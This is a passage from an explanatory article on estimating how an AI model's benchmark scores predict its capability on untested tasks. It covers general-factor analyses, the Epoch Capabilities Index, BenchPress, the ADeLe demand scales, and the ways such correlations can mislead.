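| **Zeng and Papailiopoulos, smaller set of benchmarks** | 42 | 4 | 90% |
| **Krakauer** | 19 | 5 | 90% |

The 90% figures come from principal component analyses of four or five benchmarks, which tend to give high shares, so they don't show that the general factor has grown. Krakauer suspects it has shrunk. On four benchmarks, the first component's share was 92% among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among seven from the following months, and 64% among four from September 2024 onwards, when developers began to release models trained to reason at length before answering. Krakauer accepts that four models are far too few to establish a decline.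 But a possible decline is a good reason to estimate links from recent models when there are enough of them.

A general factor summarizes correlations between test scores, but finding one does not show what produced them. They could come from a single underlying ability, from tests that draw on overlapping sets of separate skills, or from developers improving everything at once.

### What further scores add

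A one-factor model assumes that an AI model's benchmark scores are independent of one another once its general capability level is known. This makes it easy to calculate how much evidence several results provide together.

Suppose every pair of benchmarks correlates at 0.73, and a system scores exactly one standard deviation above average on each benchmark it has taken. The chance that it is at least that far above average on an untested benchmark is 35% after one score, 40% after two and 45% after five. Further scores add little, and no number of them can raise the chance above 50%, because even an evaluator who knew the system's general level exactly would be uncertain about the part of the untested score that is specific to that benchmark.

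A single outstanding score is much weaker evidence of related capabilities when the system's other scores are ordinary. A system that scores two standard deviations above average on programming, with no other results, has a 75% chance of scoring at least one standard deviation above average on security. If it has also scored exactly average on five other benchmarks, the chance is only 11%. The programming result still raises the chance, which would be 4% with the five average scores alone, but those scores show that most of the system's advantage in programming is specific to programming.

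That conclusion depends on the one-factor assumption. If programming and security share something that the other five benchmarks lack, 11% is too low.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index puts the one-number picture to practical use. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. Each model m has a capability C, each benchmark b has a difficulty D and a slope α, and all of them together determine the expected score:

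score of m on b = 1 / (1 + exp[−α × (C − D)])

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If the slope is 2, a model half a unit more capable scores 73%, and one a full unit more capable scores 88%. A unit is roughly the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. A computer finds the values that best fit all the known scores at once. Two models can therefore share a scale even if they have never taken the same test, provided that other models' scores link the tests they took.

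Ho and colleagues fitted a formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. It accounted for 71% of the variation on average for benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% for those with more than 40. Some of its errors followed a pattern, nicknamed "Claudiness". Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software-repair problems, and worse on GeoBench, which tests the reading of images, while Gemini models tended to do the reverse.

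In the index Epoch AI now publishes, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, and a model needs at least four benchmark results to be included. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may score low even if it is very capable in its own field. Partly for that reason, it also publishes separate indices for maths, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model with a general index of 155 and a maths index of 160 does as well on maths benchmarks as expected of a model with a general index of 160. The cybersecurity index is the better starting point for estimating a system's security skill, if the system has enough results to receive one.

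### Predicting a score that nobody has measured

The most direct way to test whether scores carry over from one benchmark to another is to hide some known scores and predict them from the rest. Zeng and Papailiopoulos did this with a table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks, compiled from public sources in May 2026. Only 2,604 of the 11,172 cells, or 23%, had a score. Their method, BenchPress, predicts the missing scores.

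1. It replaces each percentage score s with log[s / (100 − s)], which stretches the scale near 0 and 100. A rise from 90 to 95 then counts for almost twice as much as a rise from 50 to 60.
2. It standardises each benchmark, as in principal component analysis.
3. It makes a first guess for each empty cell from how well the model does on average and how high scores on the benchmark tend to be.
4. It adds a correction. Every model and every benchmark receives two further numbers. BenchPress multiplies the model's first number by the benchmark's first, does the same with the second numbers, and adds the products. To find the numbers, it holds those of the benchmarks fixed while it solves for those of the models, then the reverse, and repeats, with a penalty that keeps the numbers small.
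5. It converts the result back into an ordinary score.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos used two dimensions because this gave the most accurate predictions of hidden scores, and adding more made the predictions worse. Two components also accounted for more than 90% of the variation in the parts of the table with no gaps. One dimension is general capability, and all 133 benchmarks load on it in the same direction. The other separates coding and long documents from competition maths and web searches by agents, and does not rank the models by strength.

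With half of each model's scores hidden, the median error in predicting them was 4.6 percentage points. Where two models' true scores on a benchmark differed by at least five points, the completed table ranked them correctly 92% of the time. Five benchmarks, chosen to stand in for the rest, predicted each model's known scores with a median error of 3.93 points. They covered graduate-level science, very hard academic questions, competitive programming, broad knowledge and abstract puzzles. A cheaper set of five had a median error of 4.55 points.

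These last two figures make the method look slightly more accurate than it is, because Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose the five benchmarks using the same table on which they measured the error, and counted the five revealed scores as predictions with no error.

A stricter test imitates the release of a new model. For each of 27 models, BenchPress was fitted only to models released earlier, then given a few of the new model's scores at random and used to predict the others. The median error was 9.2 points with one revealed score, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. Here too the revealed scores counted as predictions with zero error, which lowers the median considerably when ten are revealed. For a model with 25 known scores, the median of all 25 errors is then only the third-smallest of the 15 errors on scores that BenchPress had to predict. The fall from 9.2 to 4.8 is better evidence that a few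 scores help a lot in predicting the rest, because fewer of these zero errors contribute to it.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos also gave the language model GPT-5.5 the scores of the five most similar models and asked it to predict the missing score. It did about as well as BenchPress when the prompt left out the names of the models and benchmarks, and its median error fell to 3.5 points when the prompt included them. The improvement may come from memorized published results, but it may also come from knowledge about the models that an evaluator has too.

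### When the prediction fails

BenchPress is unreliable for a model when no other model in the table has a similar pattern of strengths. Some models in the sample were about 40 times harder to predict than others. To find out why, Zeng and Papailiopoulos removed parts of the table and measured how the error changed.

Removing the models that most resembled the target model made predictions worse. Removing other models from the same developer had no clear effect, so the useful models are those with similar scores, whoever made them. The method predicted the newest third of the models less well when fitted to the oldest third than when fitted to the middle third. Removing benchmarks closely correlated with the one being predicted also made predictions worse, but removing every benchmark in its category did not. This fits Epoch AI's finding that categories matter little, and it suggests that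 a related subject is not enough reason to choose a test as a proxy.

BenchPress could easily fail on a system drilled on competition puzzles, like those in the earlier example. If every other model in the table had broad training, high puzzle scores would go with high scores elsewhere, and BenchPress would predict the same for this system. A few more of the system's scores could reveal the difference, but if no earlier model had the same pattern, the table would still offer little evidence about what else the system can or can't do.

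BenchPress can estimate how reliable each prediction is from the amount of nearby data and the disagreement between different methods. Among the 20% of predictions it rated most reliable, the median error was 1.8 points. An evaluator could accept those predictions and spend her testing budget on the rest.

### More than one dimension

The number of dimensions in benchmark scores depends on the tests and on how strictly the analyst counts. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) found that one factor explained almost 70% of the variation, but that as many as three components passed a standard comparison with random data of the same size.

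In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) tested six possible structures using more than 4,000 models' answers to individual questions on six benchmarks. They preferred a general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark, partly because this structure is simple to interpret. It predicted held-back answers with an average error of 0.21, where 0 is perfect, which is only slightly better than the 0.23 for a general factor alone. A more flexible version, in which the separate factors could correlate, fitted the existing correlations slightly better but had an error of 0.32 on the held-back answers.

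In this structure, a score has a part that carries over to other benchmarks and a part that doesn't, and training can raise only the second. Models tuned for chat-style instructions were much stronger on the factor specific to IFEval, which tests following instructions exactly, and weaker on the factor specific to MuSR, which tests reasoning about long stories. So a system that scores well on IFEval because of this tuning may be worse at MuSR than its general level suggests.

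Ranking the models by the general factor alone also changed the top of the leaderboard. Only one model in the top 1% stayed there, though about 90% remained in the top tenth. The highest scores tend to depend most on the part that does not carry over to other capabilities, and evaluators are often asked about the models with those scores.

A factor that looks like a capability may reflect little more than a single benchmark. *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (2026) fitted three factors to answers on individual questions and named them quantitative reasoning, procedural common sense and resistance to misconceptions. The questions most typical of these factors came mainly from GSM8K, HellaSwag and TruthfulQA, respectively. Because each factor has one main source, the skill is hard to separate from the style of the test.

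The choice of benchmarks can also hide a dimension of capability. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models a visual version of Raven's matrices, an intelligence test that involves completing patterns. The scores correlated at only 0.09 with the models' average on standard benchmarks. Among the six models that had also taken ARC-AGI-2, another test of abstract visual puzzles, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.87. These samples are tiny, but the results suggest that a general factor from mostly text-based tests may be a poor guide to visual reasoning.

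Including human test-takers makes the limits of a single scale more obvious. Most people find abstract visual puzzles easy and do little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern, so no single ranking can reproduce both. A four-axis version of the Epoch index, from September 2026, includes people and separates abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, work by agents and older question-answering tests. It predicts held-back scores much better than a single axis, which suggests that there are several dimensions. It is harder to establish what those dimensions are, because only 6% of the cells in the table have scores, and repeated fits produced different axes until the statistical model included assumptions about which people and which AI releases should do better.

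An evaluator can reasonably use the general level as a first estimate and adjust it for the extra dimensions. She should give more weight to benchmarks that have tracked B closely among earlier models. The less B resembles anything in the table, the less the scores should change her confidence.

### Ranking and absolute level

A capability claim specifies a level of performance, but a correlation only describes how models compare with one another. Suppose a system is one standard deviation above average on programming, programming scores have a correlation of 0.73 with scores on a security benchmark, and the claim is that the system will score at least 50% on the security benchmark. If earlier models averaged 30% on that benchmark with a standard deviation of 10 points, the system would have to score at least two standard deviations above average, and the probability of that is 3%. If they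 averaged 60% with the same standard deviation, the probability that the claim is true is 99%, even though the system's relative standing on programming and the correlation are the same.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) shows how much absolute levels of capability can differ between domains. It compared the best models' time horizons, the lengths of task at which they succeed half the time. These horizons ranged from 50 to more than 200 minutes on science questions, competition maths and programming, and doubled every two to six months. On tasks that involved using a computer through its screen or browser, they were 40 to 100 times shorter but were growing at a similar rate.

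If the horizon for software is 100 minutes, a horizon 40 to 100 times shorter is between 1 and 2.5 minutes. The gap is five to seven doublings, or about two years of progress at four months per doubling, which agrees with METR's estimate of the lag. Both skills were improving together, so newer models would tend to rank higher on both, and an evaluator could find a strong correlation. The evaluator would still be badly wrong to infer from an hour-long horizon in programming that a model could do an hour's work with a mouse.

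Growth rates were not always similar either. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving software took about 20 months to double. METR calls the individual estimates noisy because it often had to estimate how long tasks take people and, for some benchmarks, assume how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Poor tools may also explain part of the gap in computer use. OSWorld's developers traced 75% of the failures they examined on that benchmark to inaccurate mouse clicks. But such noise is unlikely to produce a gap of 40-fold or more, and METR still expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

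To get from a rank to a level, the evaluator needs at least a few earlier models' scores on B. With those, she can estimate B's difficulty on the Epoch scale or add B as a column to a table like the one behind BenchPress. If nobody has tested any model on B, she can't calculate a correlation or an average score. She can borrow a typical correlation, such as 0.73, if she assumes that B is like the capabilities for which people have built benchmarks. But she can then estimate only how the system is likely to compare with other models, all of which may be unable to do B.

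## Estimating the link from what the tasks require

Even if no model has attempted B, an evaluator can read B's tasks and judge what they require. One task might need university-level chemistry, a little arithmetic and a long chain of logical steps. If she knows how well the system handles each of these requirements in other tasks, she can estimate its chance of success on B without any other model's scores.

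ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels", turns this idea into a procedure. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues introduced it in a 2025 preprint, *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, and tried it on 15 language models. *Nature* published the final version in 2026.

### Rating the tasks

ADeLe has 18 scales. Eleven cover cognitive abilities, such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and identifying relevant information. Five cover knowledge of the natural, applied, formal and social sciences, and of everyday facts. The last two cover how unusual a task is and how long a fully competent person would need to do it, which make a task harder without calling for a particular ability. A nineteenth number, unguessability, is the chance that a guess would be wrong, so a multiple-choice question with four options gets 75%.

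Each scale has a written rubric that describes levels from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more, with three example tasks per level. To make the levels comparable across scales, Zhou and colleagues used the rule of thumb that about one person in 10 can solve a task at level 2, one in 100 at level 3, one in 1,000 at level 4, and so on. On the knowledge scales, levels 1 to 5 run roughly from primary school to graduate study.

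OpenAI's GPT-4o rated each question on each scale. It received the rubric and the question, reasoned step by step and gave a whole number. The test set has 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, which makes almost 290,000 ratings. To check them, five of the paper's authors rated a sample of 900 questions, with three people on each, and settled large disagreements by discussion. Agreement between GPT-4o and the authors averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 usually counts as good. Agreement among the authors before their discussion averaged 0.83.

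### From a success curve to an ability

To measure a system's ability on one scale, researchers first run it on the whole test set. For each level of the scale, they then keep only the questions on which no other demand is higher. Level 3 of logical reasoning, for instance, includes questions rated 3 for logic and at most 3 for everything else. Without this filter, failures due to obscure chemistry would count against the system's logic. Finally, they plot the share of correct answers against the level and fit an S-shaped curve:

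chance of success at level d = 1 / (1 + exp[s × (d − a)])

The ability a is the demand level at which the system succeeds half the time, and s is how steeply success falls as demand rises. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses a curve of the same shape, but a model's position in that index depends on the scores of all the other models, whereas a depends only on the system's own answers.

Llama-3.1-405B, for example, had an ability of 4.3 on knowledge of natural sciences and answered 62% of the questions behind that curve correctly. Zhou and colleagues point out that if someone filled the test with copies of the level-5 questions, the model's accuracy would fall below 40% but its ability would still be 4.3. However, choosing different questions could change the ability estimate, because it would change which other demands accompany each level.

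### Two tasks that look alike

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a system can do two code-review tasks. Each shows a 100-line function and asks which line contains a security flaw. The flaw is a missing length check in the first task and, in the second, a misuse of an encryption scheme that few people outside the field would recognise. A benchmark designer might well put both tasks under the same heading. The numbers here are invented, and all demands not shown are low.

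| | System's ability | Demand of the length-check task | Demand of the encryption task |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Logical reasoning** | 4.5 | 3 | 3 |
| **Identifying relevant information** | 4.5 | 3 | 3 |
| **Knowledge of formal sciences, including computing** | 4.0 | 3 | 5 |

If s is 1 for every curve, the curves at level 3 give a 73% to 82% chance of success on the first task. The second task's highest demand is for knowledge, at level 5, where the knowledge curve gives a chance of only 27%. An evaluator who had seen the system do well on tasks of the first kind and judged the second kind by its appearance would be far too confident that the system would succeed on the second task.

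The reverse inference is much safer. A system that reliably finds the encryption flaw can probably find the missing length check too, because finding the length check demands no more on any scale. A correlation coefficient can't show this difference, since it is the same in both directions.

Real examples are harder to interpret. OlymMATH is a set of olympiad-style maths problems in an easy and a hard version. A 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained to imitate that larger model) solved 62% of the easy problems and 13% of the hard ones. In the supplement to the *Nature* version, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) explain that the easy problems mostly require reasoning at around level 3, while more of the hard ones require level 4. The model's ability is close to these levels, where its success rate falls fastest as demands increase. The explanation is plausible,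 but they gave it after the scores were known, and several other demands were also slightly higher in the hard version.

A task can also become harder without requiring more of the ability being tested. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee et al., 2025) found that models that solved small versions of puzzles such as the Towers of Hanoi failed at large ones, and concluded that the models could not really reason. According to Zhou and colleagues, a larger puzzle mainly takes longer to solve and still requires only moderate reasoning. If they are right, the failure is evidence that the models will fail at other long tasks, but weak evidence about how they will do on short tasks that need harder reasoning.

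This way of predicting B assumes that a system's results on A add nothing to the prediction once its abilities are known. That holds only if the scales capture everything relevant that the two tasks share. The scale for formal sciences, for example, combines mathematics, logic, statistics and computing. A system drilled on competition maths could score very well on it and still do poorly on questions about encryption.

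### Training a predictor

Most tasks make several demands at once, and separate curves do not show how those demands combine. Zhou and colleagues therefore trained a predictor for each of the 15 models that uses a question's 19 numbers to estimate the probability that the model will answer correctly. Each predictor is a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree learns from the model's record of right and wrong answers to sort questions by a series of tests, such as whether the logical demand is above 3. The predictors do not use the ability estimates.

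Their main measure of success is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. This is the probability that the predictor gave a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen question that the model got right than to a randomly chosen question that it got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect predictor scores 1. If a predictor gives chances of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 to three questions that the model answers correctly, and 0.7 and 0.3 to two that it gets wrong, five of the six possible pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.83.

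Zhou and colleagues ran three tests of increasing difficulty. In the first, they trained the predictor on other questions from the same tasks. In the second, they withheld whole tasks from its training, and in the third, whole benchmarks. Every row of the table except the first gives averages over the 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones.

| AUROC of predictors using | Seen tasks | Unseen tasks | Unseen benchmarks |
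|---|---|---|---|
| **All 19 numbers, for GPT-4o alone** | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| **All 19 numbers** | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| **A language model trained on the questions' text** | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| **Averaged word embeddings** | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| **Six of the 19 numbers** | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| **One overall difficulty rating** | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The two baselines in the preprint predict success from a question's wording. One is a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained for the purpose, and the other uses word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words. Both lose more accuracy than the demand ratings do on new material, and on unseen benchmarks the embeddings do slightly worse than guessing. Predicting from a model's average score alone would give an AUROC of 0.5, because the average is the same for every question.

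GPT-4o was the most predictable of the 15 models. The three figures for o1, the most accurate model, were 0.85, 0.81 and 0.71. The last column matters most to an evaluator who has no test of B, because tasks from the same benchmark often share a source and a style. The method is useful but far from decisive in that column.

The bottom row, taken from the supplement, qualifies the success of the scales. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o rate each question's difficulty from 1 to 5 and trained a predictor on that rating alone. The predictor trained on the 19 numbers beat it by 0.11 on seen tasks but by only about 0.05 on unseen benchmarks, where the single rating did slightly better for two of the models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. So most of what carries over to a new benchmark may be a rough measure of difficulty. The detailed profile is still more informative when the evaluator needs to know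 why a task is hard, as with the encryption task.

AUROC measures only whether the predictions are in the right order, so a predictor can score well even if all its probabilities are too high. Zhou and colleagues therefore also measured the average gap between predicted and actual success rates. For GPT-4o, it was about 1 percentage point on seen tasks, 2 on unseen tasks and 6 on unseen benchmarks. An evaluator who needs a credence and not just a ranking should check this gap too.

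The supplement also describes a formula that needs no training. It compares the system's ability with the demand on each scale and averages the results, and its best version had an AUROC of 0.76. Averaging gives too little weight to a single decisive demand. With the geometric mean, one of the averages tested, raising the knowledge demand from 3 to 5 in the code-review example would lower the predicted chance of success by only about 5%, because the other 18 terms stay the same.

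### Chosen scales or discovered factors

Researchers who use factor analysis infer the number of dimensions from the data. In an essay urging others to adopt its method, the ADeLe Team argues that this works for people because the population is stable and psychologists have spent decades assembling diverse tests, but that neither condition holds for AI.

The population of models matters because factor analysis can find only dimensions along which scores vary. If nearly every model in a generation has a capability, or nearly every model lacks it, scores hardly vary and no factor appears, however important the capability is. The next generation may then produce different factors. The choice of tests matters because a set of mostly maths and reasoning tests cannot reveal abilities that none of them requires. The team points out that studies of language models have so far found anywhere from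 one to three dimensions. It considers so few underlying capabilities inconsistent with the models' uneven strengths and weaknesses.

Defenders of factor analysis can reasonably reply that two dimensions already predict scores well, as the BenchPress results in the previous section show. Disagreement about the number and names of the factors matters less if the predictions are accurate. Unevenness also doesn't rule out a small number of general dimensions, because each benchmark can have its own specific component as well, as in the structure that Hardy and colleagues preferred.

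The two successes are hard to compare. BenchPress predicts a model's overall score on a benchmark, while ADeLe's predictor estimates the chance of success on each question, and a method could do well at one and badly at the other. BenchPress needs scores on B from some other models, and these are of little use if every model fails. ADeLe needs examples of B's tasks and a record of the system's answers to other questions. The evaluator should probably start with earlier models' scores on B if they exist and vary. If B is new, or no model has yet succeeded at it, rating the tasks may be the only way to get an estimate.

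ADeLe still depends on a population, since its levels refer to how many people could solve a task, though the human population is much more stable than the population of AI models. The team also concedes that the initial choice of scales is not very important, provided that researchers test how well the scales predict each model's results.

### What the scales leave out

The newest models in the study were o1 and the models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and the ADeLe Team acknowledges that much more powerful models and agents have appeared since the preprint. o1 answered 84% of the questions correctly, and very few questions were hard enough to show the limits of its abilities. Ability scores above 5 are extrapolated, partly by assuming that success falls to zero at level 20. On many scales, the present questions would probably give little more than a lower limit on a current frontier model's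 ability. Zhou and colleagues propose a second set of rubrics to divide the top level further.

The questions also cover a limited range of work. All are text, and Zhou and colleagues left out tasks that need long answers or have several valid ones, because these are hard to grade automatically. They then removed about 12% of the remaining questions because two AI graders did not clearly agree on GPT-4o's answers. Predictions may be less accurate for messier work, such as an agent searching a large codebase for flaws, and the scales do not cover everything such an agent does.

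Because Zhou and colleagues chose the scales in advance, an ability they overlooked can affect the predictions only if it correlates with one they included. Some of the scales are also based on little data, such as the roughly 300 questions used for the curves for understanding other minds. In the table, six of the 19 numbers predict almost as well as all 19 on unseen benchmarks, but dropping the rest would be risky because different numbers mattered most for different families of models.

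GPT-4o was also one of the models whose success the ratings had to predict, so as the rater it might label tasks difficult because they are difficult for it. Zhou and colleagues repeated the ratings with DeepSeek-V3, and GPT-4o was still the most predictable model, with an AUROC of 0.85 on unseen tasks. The rater's quality matters, since the average AUROC for all 15 models on unseen tasks fell from 0.81 to 0.76 when the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B did the rating. Even GPT-4o made some large mistakes. For example, it rated a question about fertilisation at level 4 for knowledge of applied sciences, where the human raters gave 0. An evaluator who relies on one high rating should therefore read the question herself.

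The team that designed the scales also produced all these results. Other researchers have begun to use the scales. *Scales++* (2025) uses 16 of them, again with ratings by GPT-4o, to choose small subsets of benchmark questions that are cheaper to run. This shows that the ratings have another use, but it does not test whether they predict success on an unfamiliar capability. Before relying on the method for B, an evaluator can run a small test by rating some tasks that the system has already attempted, hiding the results, and checking how well the predictions match them.

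## Finding out whether a correlation between capabilities is misleading

Suppose programming and security scores correlate at 0.73 among earlier models. Six checks can help an evaluator find out whether that correlation is misleading for a new system, given what she already knows about it. Five need only a table of scores and some facts about the models and tests in it. The sixth is an experiment in which she trains a model on programming and measures whether its security score improves.

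### Mixed generations

New models score higher than old ones on almost everything, so a table that covers several years can show a strong correlation between two unrelated capabilities, or even between two that trade off against each other. Here are invented scores for six models.

| Generation | Score on A | Score on B |
|---|---|---|
| **Old** | 20 | 40 |
| **Old** | 30 | 30 |
| **Old** | 40 | 20 |
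| **New** | 70 | 90 |
| **New** | 80 | 80 |
| **New** | 90 | 70 |

The average score is 55 on both tests. Multiplying each model's difference from the average on A by its difference from the average on B and adding up the products gives 3,350. The squared differences add up to 4,150 on each test, so the correlation is 3,350 / 4,150, or 0.81. Within each generation, though, the model with the highest score on A has the lowest score on B, and the correlation is −1.

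A straight line fitted to all six models predicts a score of 83 on B for a model that scores 90 on A, and 67 for a model that scores 70 on A. The new models with those scores on A scored 70 and 90 on B. An evaluator who knows that her system is new should therefore expect a lower score on B when its score on A is higher. Switching to ranks doesn't solve the problem, since the pooled rank correlation is still 0.54.

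A correlation between capabilities may be misleading if it drops sharply, or changes sign, among models released within a few months of one another. If there are too few such models to compare, an evaluator can subtract the average score for models of the same age from each model's score and correlate the remainders. Krakauer did this for 19 models and five benchmarks by fitting a straight line to scores over time. Release date accounted for 47% of the variance on GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic, and 72% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. With the trend removed, all ten correlations between pairs of benchmarks were still positive and averaged 0.71, and the first principal component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%.

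Krakauer gives the average correlation before the correction as 0.82. But a different set of eight benchmarks has that same figure, and a 90% share on five benchmarks implies about 0.87, so the drop to 0.71 was probably larger than it looks. Even so, the passage of time accounts for only part of these correlations. Progress may not be linear, in which case some of the remaining 0.71 also comes from mixing model generations.

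Other data suggest a similarly important effect. *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems* (2026) found that release date alone explained 35% of the variance between systems on eight recent benchmarks. If release date explains that much of the variance on each of two benchmarks, their scores would correlate at about 0.35 even if nothing else connected them.

With enough models, it is easy to split the table and check whether a correlation holds in each part. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* split its 53 models into older and newer groups at October 2024, repeated its analyses in each group, and concluded that the older, weaker models were not responsible for its findings.

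### A common cause the evaluator already knows

Two capabilities that don't depend on each other can still be correlated because larger models tend to be better at both. Ryan Othniel Kearns, in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, measured this effect in 4,395 models from a public leaderboard, using their scores on 19 tasks that ranged from counting objects to detecting sarcasm. For each task, Kearns fitted an S-shaped curve that predicts a model's score from its number of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). The average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48 after Kearns subtracted these predictions from the scores.

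A standard formula shows why it fell by about that much. If A and B correlate at r, and their correlations with size are s and t, then

correlation with size removed = (r − s × t) / √[(1 − s²) × (1 − t²)]

In Kearns's data, size accounted for between 12% and 52% of the variation in scores, depending on the task. If size accounts for 30% of the variation in each of two tasks, the product of their correlations with size (s × t) is 0.30. Controlling for size then reduces a correlation of 0.64 between the tasks to (0.64 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30) = 0.49.

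The correlation an evaluator should use depends on what she already knows about the system. Suppose it scores one standard deviation above average on A. If she doesn't know the system's size, this result raises her credence that it is at least one standard deviation above average on B from 16% to 32%, because a good score on A suggests a large model. If she already knows that the system is one standard deviation larger than average, her credence starts at 29% and rises to 38%. Her final credence is higher in the second case, but the test raises it by only 9 percentage points instead of 16.

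Many evaluators don't know a model's size. Krakauer could record a parameter count for only 13 of 39 major models. Evaluators do usually know the release date, the developer and some other scores, and each of these can have the same role here as size.

Kearns goes further and concludes that the general factor other researchers have found is "illusory" and a proxy for model size. The evidence for this is mixed. A plain factor model produced one dominant factor with 72% of the variation that the tasks shared. Kearns's own model, which includes size and allows for curved relationships, split it into factors of 41%, 36% and 14%. But a version with the curves and without size gave almost the same split, so accounting for size can't explain it. A large common dimension also remained after size was removed, and its share of the total variance fell only from about 62% to 49%.

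The prediction test is also inconclusive. Kearns hid each task in turn and predicted the scores of the best-performing fifth of models from the other tasks. The average squared error was 1.16 with the new statistical model and 1.47 with a rival based on principal components. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.637), and about 70% of it came from a single task. Predictions from size alone were much worse, with an error of 3.56. The scores on other tasks therefore contained a good deal of information about the hidden score that size did not, which is evidence that the link is more than a side effect of scale.

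An evaluator can also remove too much. Krakauer subtracted the first principal component from the five benchmarks and found that the remaining correlations averaged −0.24, which he takes as a sign that models gain some skills at the expense of others. But subtracting a component that weights five benchmarks almost equally forces each model's remaining scores to add up to nearly zero. A model above its expected score on one benchmark must then be below it on others, so the average correlation has to be close to −1/4, whatever the models are like. An evaluator should instead remove the effects of things she knows independently of the scores, such as size or date.

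### A changed population

A correlation that held among earlier models can weaken when developers change how they build them. If this has happened, the correlation will depend heavily on which models are included. Krakauer's finding that the first component's share fell from 92% to 64% may be an example, but the 64% comes from only four models. In a more reliable comparison, with five benchmarks and seven models in each of two earlier periods, the share fell from 92% to 77%, though seven models is still very few.

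A fall in the correlation between two capabilities may not mean that they have become less related. Suppose a general level accounts for 80% of the variance on both test A and test B, so that they correlate at 0.80. In a group of models where the standard deviation of the general level is half as large, the shared part of the variance drops from 0.80 to 0.20. The part specific to each test stays at 0.20, so the correlation falls to 0.20 / 0.40 = 0.50. It falls because the models are more alike, as the best models of one year tend to be. Saturated benchmarks make them look even more alike.

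Either way, the evaluator should use the lower figure for a system she already knows to be among the best of its year, because the broad correlation mostly describes how strong models differ from weak ones.

The choice of models can even reverse a correlation. *BenchScope* (2026) compared scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, with scores on MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories. Across 4,576 models from a public leaderboard, the correlation was about 0.5, or 0.32 after correcting for model size. In a curated subset of 188 models, the size-corrected correlation was −0.625. *BenchScope* suggests that the choice of models or differences in training style may explain the reversal. An evaluator whose system resembles the 188 models would draw the wrong conclusion from the full leaderboard, even after correcting for size.

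A researcher can test how much her estimate depends on any single model by leaving out one model at a time. When Krakauer did this with 19 models, removing DeepSeek V3 changed the weights in the first component about three times as much as removing a typical model did. If one model has that much influence on her correlation, she should find out what is unusual about it before relying on the result.

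### What developers chose to improve

Developers' choices about which capabilities to work on can themselves produce correlations between capabilities. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Burnham describes two possible worlds in which benchmark scores would look much the same.

In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well models do at tasks that seem unrelated. Developers can only raise that ability, which makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and improving each one takes separate work. Customers want models that can do many things, so developers improve all of these abilities, and the scores still rise together.

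Scores on capabilities A and B may have risen together in earlier models because both depend on the same underlying ability, or only because developers worked on both. If a developer then works hard on A and neglects B, a high score on A is still good evidence of B under the first explanation, but poor evidence under the second.

Burnham ran a principal component analysis on benchmarks created since 2023 to see what was left after the general dimension. The first component captured about half of the variance, and the second was borderline significant compared with random data. Models rank high on the second component if they are good at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, and relatively weak at vision and very hard maths. The top five were all Claude models and the bottom five were all from OpenAI, which is why the component got the nickname "Claudiness" mentioned earlier.

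Burnham reads this as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding and its models did not become exceptional at advanced maths as a by-product. The evidence is slight because the component is borderline and because Burnham filled gaps in the underlying table with the scores of the most similar models, which could make models in the same family look more alike than they are.

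Developers' spending on training may be a better clue. Barber and Denain, in a guest post for Epoch AI's newsletter, cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion in a year on reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which developers train models by trial and error. A developer would have less reason to buy environments for many separate fields if training in one field improved performance in all of them. But Burnham points out that developers might buy these environments and still get excellent transfer from them.

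Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview became skilled at security without training on security tasks, which is consistent with a deep link between programming and security. This one case doesn't show that programming is as deeply linked to biology or law.

Burnham proposes testing this directly by finding an uncontaminated benchmark that measures something unusual and checking whether its scores follow the general dimension. If they do, developers' separate efforts can't be the reason, since nobody had a motive to work on what the benchmark measures. But outsiders don't know what models saw in training, so they don't know what is unusual for a model. People also tend to notice benchmarks on which the top models do badly, which would bias the choice towards tests that fail to correlate.

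Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) still lists the cause of the correlations as an open question, but it reports two results that bear on Burnham's test. Models have improved at puzzles from a game that Epoch AI hasn't disclosed and that developers are unlikely to have trained them on. Models also write large programs nearly as well in languages with little training data as in common ones. These results count against an extreme version of the contingent world, in which models improve only at what developers train. They don't show how far transfer reaches, which Epoch AI considers less clear for tasks that are further from the training data or harder to check.

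### Scores that reflect the test

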